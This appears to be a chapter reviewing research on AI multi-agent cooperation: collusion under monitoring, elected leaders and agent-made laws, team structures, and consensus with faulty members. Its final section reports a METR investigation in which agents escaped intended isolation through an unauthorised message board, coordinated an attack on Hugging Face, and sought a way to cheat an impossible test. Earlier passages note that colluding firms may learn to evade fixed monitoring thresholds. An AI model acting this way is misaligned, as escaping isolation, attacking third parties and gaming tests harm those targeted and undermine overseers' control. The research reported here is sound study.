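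In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to stop language-model firms from dividing a market like this. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings under three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and a public system of monitoring and penalties. In the third condition, software looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good, and issued a warning when it found them. Repeated violations brought fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of the round's profit, and sometimes a temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

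A self-interested firm has reason to comply if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of a penalty, S its expected size and Δπ the extra profit from collusion. In the example, Δπ is about 356. The first fine would take 630 of the 1,800, so it deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 56 per cent of the time. For a fine of 100 per cent, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

Each condition had 90 runs:

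| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average severity, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. This result is weak evidence about rules that players agree on themselves, because the experimenters wrote the ban. Ostrom's players worked out their own agreements and could scold whoever broke them.

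Deterrence was also incomplete, as the software imposed 427 fines and 81 of the 90 groups received at least one warning or penalty. The software looked for much the same patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting competition. The researchers warn that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Profits fell, but fines would lower them even if buyers paid as much as before.

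### Elected leaders and home-made laws

The rules in both the ban and the fines came from outside the group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), GovSim agents elect a leader. Before each harvest, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive propose policies, and the other agents vote. The winner's policy becomes part of every agent's instructions, but each agent still decides its own catch in private. Only the leader sees everyone's true catch, and in some versions the leader may lie about it.

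Across several high-performing models, elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6 per cent and social welfare by 55.4 per cent. Voters most often chose candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward. These leaders had weaker incentives to rely on than the water master on the irrigation channel, because a farmer who ignored her timetable lost part of his harvest, while a fisher who ignores a catch limit catches more fish.

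Some of the improvement may have come from the candidates' personalities. Every group with elections had at least one candidate designed to care about others, while groups without leaders had only neutral members. Faulkner and colleagues also tested unelected leaders and found that elected ones did best, so personality is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Rehm went further and let agents make binding laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, software tests it, and the group votes. If a majority approves, the law applies in every later round. It can limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or exile a member. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, and starves once its catch and savings no longer cover that. The table shows how often the lake lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, in 40 runs per condition:

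| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the last row, the lake can feed exactly four agents, so exiling one would balance supply and demand. Agents often proposed this, but laws that named the agent to be exiled passed 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for catch limits.

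Rehm then held repeated votes on slightly different versions of one exile law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named an agent who would leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen in some future crisis. Buchanan and Tullock's calculations also depended on whether people know in advance who will lose.

Giving the group a shared treasury helped more than letting one agent enact laws alone. In the lake with the lowest capacity, survival under a single lawmaker was 15 per cent, not significantly better than under majority rule. Survival was 27.5 per cent when the group started with 100 units in a treasury, which agents still had to vote to share out. Five agents fall 7 units short each round at this capacity, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for more than 14 rounds. All five members survived in ten of the 40 groups with a treasury. A group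 that can compensate members who lose out may therefore have less need of someone who can overrule them.

### Fairness between unequal agents

Designers can also change agents' objectives. A common method for agents that learn from rewards is to subtract points when their rewards are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can backfire when the agents start from unequal positions.

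They give an example in which two prisoners face the same dilemma, but one has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, they serve 1 and 6 years. If only the prisoner with the conviction defects, they serve 3 and 5. Suppose each agent loses half a point for every year of difference between the sentences. The table shows the disadvantaged prisoner's score against a partner who cooperates:

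| Situation | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| No extra sentence | −1 | −1.5 |
| Five extra years, comparing sentences directly | −8.5 | −6 |
| Five extra years, with rescaled rewards | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The penalty makes cooperation the better choice for equals, but it favours defection for the disadvantaged prisoner, because defecting narrows the gap from five years to two. To solve this, Demir and colleagues measure each agent's reward on a scale from its own worst result to its own best before comparing the rewards. Mutual cooperation is then two-thirds of the way up both scales, so neither agent is behind. They also hold agents with more influence over the environment to a higher standard. In simulations of longer unequal dilemmas, cooperation developed faster with their method than with earlier ones.

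Rescaling removes the incentive to defect by treating the five extra years as given. That is reasonable for judging how cooperative an agent has been, but it would also judge a king against what kings can get, which would hide much of the inequality that a critic of his power would object to. As in Gauthier's bargain, the result depends on which advantages the parties are allowed to bring with them.

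### Power outside the game

Whoever runs these simulations has more power than any agent in them. A firm in *Institutional AI* can't hide its money from the software that fines it, and a trader can't bribe the mediator. Rehm's agents write their own laws, but the software rejects some proposals and carries out the rest. The results therefore apply best to a platform whose operator can block a transaction or deduct a payment. They apply less well to agents owned by rival companies or states, where there may be no such operator.

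Small groups also make restraint easier. If an agent leaves a ton of fish in a half-full lake, that ton becomes two by the next month. An equal share of the two tons is 0.4 tons in a group of five, but 0.04 tons in a group of fifty. The largest group here had 18 agents, not counting added cheats.

In GovSim and the marketplace, the same model also played every ordinary member, so the agents probably reasoned alike. Piatti and colleagues partly varied this by adding a newcomer, told to care only about its own profit, to four established GPT-4o agents. Survival fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the catch was shared much less equally. CoopEval and *Institutional AI* mixed different models and still found large effects, so their main results are more likely to hold in a varied population.

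The agents' stakes are harder to compare with people's. Rehm found that a single sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. People's willingness to die for a group may also depend on the wording of the question, but probably much less. The agents' choices about removal are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they had something real to lose.

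A more demanding experiment would replace the software regulator with another self-interested agent, pay it from the fines, and let the firms bribe it, as players could in Muthukrishna and colleagues' experiment.

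## Do AI agents that share a goal need someone in charge?

Each agent in those simulations had its own score to protect. When a company puts several agents on one job, it can give them all the same goal, so none gains by cheating the others. The team still has to divide the work, catch mistakes and settle disagreements. A supervisor can do all three, but other arrangements can also work, and researchers have begun to compare them.

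### Three ways to run a team

Suppose three agents have to assess a merger. In a supervised team, a fourth agent, the supervisor, assigns one worker the regulatory news, another the company's filings and the third the effects on operations. The workers report only to the supervisor, which checks their reports against each other, sends back anything that looks wrong, and writes the final answer.

In a team of peers, the agents read and criticise each other's findings for several rounds and then vote. No agent can overrule the others. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a program merges the answers.

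If the program merges answers by majority vote, it can correct some mistakes. Three agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will produce a correct majority 78 per cent of the time. But if all three run the same model and make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these three arrangements with a single agent and with a hybrid, in which supervised workers can also talk to each other. (The lead author is Yubin Kim, not the Kyoung-Cheol Kim who criticised game theory.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The results don't test voting, because the program only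 joined the independent teams' answers together.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in five of the six sets, averaged across models:

| Task | One agent | Supervised | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |

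The sixth set was command-line tasks. A single agent solved 34 per cent of them, a supervised team 28 per cent and an independent team 35 per cent.

Supervision helped greatly in financial analysis, but teams of peers did nearly as well there and did better than supervised teams in office tasks and web research. In planning and software, a single agent beat every kind of team. Supervised teams solved an average of 44 per cent of tasks across all six sets, compared with 45.5 per cent for single agents.

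### When a team gets in its own way

Teams gained a lot on the financial tasks and lost a lot on the planning tasks because the financial work was easier to divide. It had parts that several agents could research at once. In a Minecraft planning task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, laid out the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A supervised team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, because the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, so complexity alone can't explain the difference in results.

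Talking also used up the shared budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per problem, a supervised team about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, or roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and about 170 per turn for the supervised team. A company willing to pay for more tokens might therefore get more from a team than these results suggest.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the problems. The results for planning and software tasks fit this rule, but in office tasks, agents working as peers did better than a single agent, which solved 63 per cent. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tasks.

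However, the statistical support for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The one term in the paper's model that passes the strictest test shows only that problems easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents fails that test.

They also estimated how the number of turns grows with the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a team from five to ten agents roughly triples the number of turns, to about 157. With a fixed token budget, that would leave about 30 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues infer that teams of more than three or four agents run into a hard limit under such a budget. But in their own test with up to nine agents, one of the two models did best with seven.

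*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications in teams, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, although total use kept rising as teams grew. Token use doesn't measure how well the applications worked. The best team size evidently depends on the model and the task.

A supervised team doesn't necessarily need its most capable model at the top. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in web research, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong supervisor. With Anthropic's models, a weak supervisor and strong workers solved 42 per cent of the tasks, compared with 32 per cent for a team of only strong models. The supervisor has formal authority, but the workers who read the sources may hold much of the real authority.

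### Which mistakes a supervisor catches

A supervisor sees all the reports side by side, so it can notice when one worker has forgotten something another has established. Kim and colleagues measured how often different errors occurred:

| Error | One agent | Supervised | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% | 11.2% | 24.1% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
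| Accumulated errors in calculation | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0% |

Peers caught many of the same errors by challenging each other. Workers in the hybrid teams had a supervisor and also talked to each other, yet misunderstandings rose to 12.4 per cent. Adding a second way to coordinate can therefore create more confusion than it removes.

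Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times among peers and 4.4 times under supervision. These figures estimate the extra work caused by errors, based on records of what the agents did, rather than the increase in wrong answers. On average, independent teams failed less than 1.2 times as often as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, their measure of error growth had no significant effect on success. The evidence that checking catches errors is stronger than the evidence for any of these multiples.

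### Agreeing when some members are faulty

Peers can check each other only if they eventually settle on an answer, and one malfunctioning or hostile member can make that difficult. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the classical result for N members who can all message each other, B of whom are faulty. A procedure that guarantees agreement exists only if

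N ≥ 3B + 1

Three members therefore can't reliably agree if one of them lies. Suppose Ann and Bob are honest, and Carl tells Ann to attack and Bob to retreat. Bob tells Ann that Carl said "retreat". Ann can't tell whether Carl gave them different messages or Bob is misreporting Carl's message. A fourth member's report can break the tie.

The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents who simply talk may not find it. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a deliberately easy task. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason that everyone can read, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all its honest members end with the same number and one of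 them started with it.

Groups with no faulty members succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3 per cent. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when its instructions didn't mention saboteurs, but in 59.1 per cent when they warned that there might be some. There were no saboteurs in either case, so the warning alone made agreement harder.

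When all the members were honest, a rule that everyone adopts the lowest number from the first round would have solved the task every time. A chair who picked one of the numbers would also have solved it, much as the water master on the irrigation channel settles who goes first. The agents had no conflict of interest, but they lacked a shared way to choose among equally good answers. The task also required complete agreement, which is slow to reach in human groups too, whereas the peers in Kim and colleagues' study could settle a question by voting.

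Berdoz and colleagues then put between one and four faulty agents into groups with eight honest ones. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced success. The faulty agents mostly kept the group from finishing and rarely led it to an invalid number. A group with four faulty agents has twelve members and needs eight votes to stop, so if all four refuse, a single hesitant honest member can keep the game going.

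The classical limit allows up to three faulty members in a group of twelve, and tolerating four would require a group of thirteen. The faulty agents were also weaker than those in the theorem, because they had to send everyone the same message. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* likewise found that agents could fail to agree even when the number of faulty agents was well within the limit. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small Qwen3 models and one sabotage strategy, so larger models may do much better.

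A supervisor who can end the discussion would remove the most common failure in this experiment, but would not help if the supervisor were the faulty member. Other researchers have tried to protect agents from faulty peers without using a supervisor. Reliable agents can pick up errors from unreliable ones, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent judge how far to trust the answers it receives, discard the doubtful ones and revise its own answer over several rounds.

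### Bullock's ideal bureaucracy

Justin Bullock, Kyoung-Cheol Kim's co-author, made a more ambitious case for hierarchy in 2021. He proposed organising AI agents as an ideal bureaucracy, as described by the sociologist Max Weber. Weber compared bureaucracy's advantage over other forms of administration to that of machines over hand production. In his ideal, each official holds a post with fixed duties, works under a superior and applies general rules learned in training. The organisation keeps running when an official leaves, because someone else with the same training can fill the post.

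Bullock suggested that AI agents could fill such posts. Each would have a narrow task and limited authority, and higher authorities would promote agents to more influential positions. People would control the whole structure democratically. He hoped this would keep many capable agents working towards agreed goals, even if some were imperfectly aligned with those goals. He presented the idea as a sketch and was unsure how much it would help with a superintelligent system.

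The supervised teams in Kim and colleagues' study have only a small part of this structure, with one level of command, no general rules of office and no promotion. The results support checking and the division of labour on some tasks, but the study doesn't test whether a full bureaucracy could control agents whose goals differ from its own.

The plan's weakest point is the top. A bureaucracy can replace a failed subordinate easily, but it also carries out a mistaken order from its head efficiently. Suppose a supervisor misreads the assignment in 10 per cent of jobs, which ruins everyone's work. If three peers each misread it equally often, and separately, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. The supervisor may still be worth having if it catches enough other errors:

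| Team | Reads the job correctly | Then finishes without an error | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 97.2% | 80% | 78% |
| Careful supervisor | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Less careful supervisor | 90% | 85% | 77% |

The peers lose their advantage if they all run one model that misreads the same instruction in the same way.

A supervisor who misuses authority is more dangerous than one who makes mistakes. Weber warned that bureaucracy is a precise instrument that can serve any interest that controls it. *Reflection of Hierarchical Relationship via Nuanced Conditioning of Game Theory Approach* argues similarly that, with AI, control of the top position or another critical one becomes crucial when it affects something like an unmanned missile system. Critics of Bullock's proposal added that ambitious officials often learn to game bureaucratic rules, and that capable AI agents could do the same.

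Bullock replied that many faults of bureaucracies come from limits on people's ability to process and share information, which AI might overcome. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since communication among their agents grew much faster than team size. Bullock also accepted that a strict hierarchy adapts slowly, but thought designers might deliberately give up some adaptability in return for control.

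*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes a related but more modest proposal. It recommends learning from research on how firms grow and weighing what each extra agent adds against what it costs to run and maintain.

### Leaders nobody appointed

A group without an appointed supervisor can still end up with a leader. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulated simple agents that gathered food in threes, with one acting as a temporary speaker. Stable hierarchies developed without any permanent appointment, as long as inherited ability varied enough between generations. This result follows partly from the model's design, because more capable agents are more likely to become speakers.

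A far larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a security test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

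Nobody had given these agents a joint project, but many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, so they had a common interest in finding a way to pass anyway. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few separate escapes, helpers launched by a single agent, or a test designed for groups, but found that completely separate agents had formed large teams. Cotra was one of METR's investigators, so her account does not independently confirm the report.

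One agent became an important coordinator about ten hours after the board began. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of them on. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. The agents also developed shared rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. These rules helped them avoid interfering with each other, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

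OpenAI had not created this coordinator's role. Its influence was more like the water master's, because other agents benefited from having someone divide the work. Later, as other coordinators became more active, its share of the assignments fell to about 5 per cent.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An exchange model explains this poorly, because an agent whose run ended could not receive anything in return. But the sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and many agents believed they could no longer get a passing score. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

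METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. During the period METR studied, the group did not find the general way of cheating it was looking for. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, so the figures for assignments are rough.

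Activity in the attack fell sharply once the runs of all the central coordinators METR identified had ended, as would be expected if the group had come to depend on a few leaders. But the loss of the coordinators may not have been the main cause, because many ordinary agents' runs ended at about the same time and the attack had produced little that helped agents pass the test.
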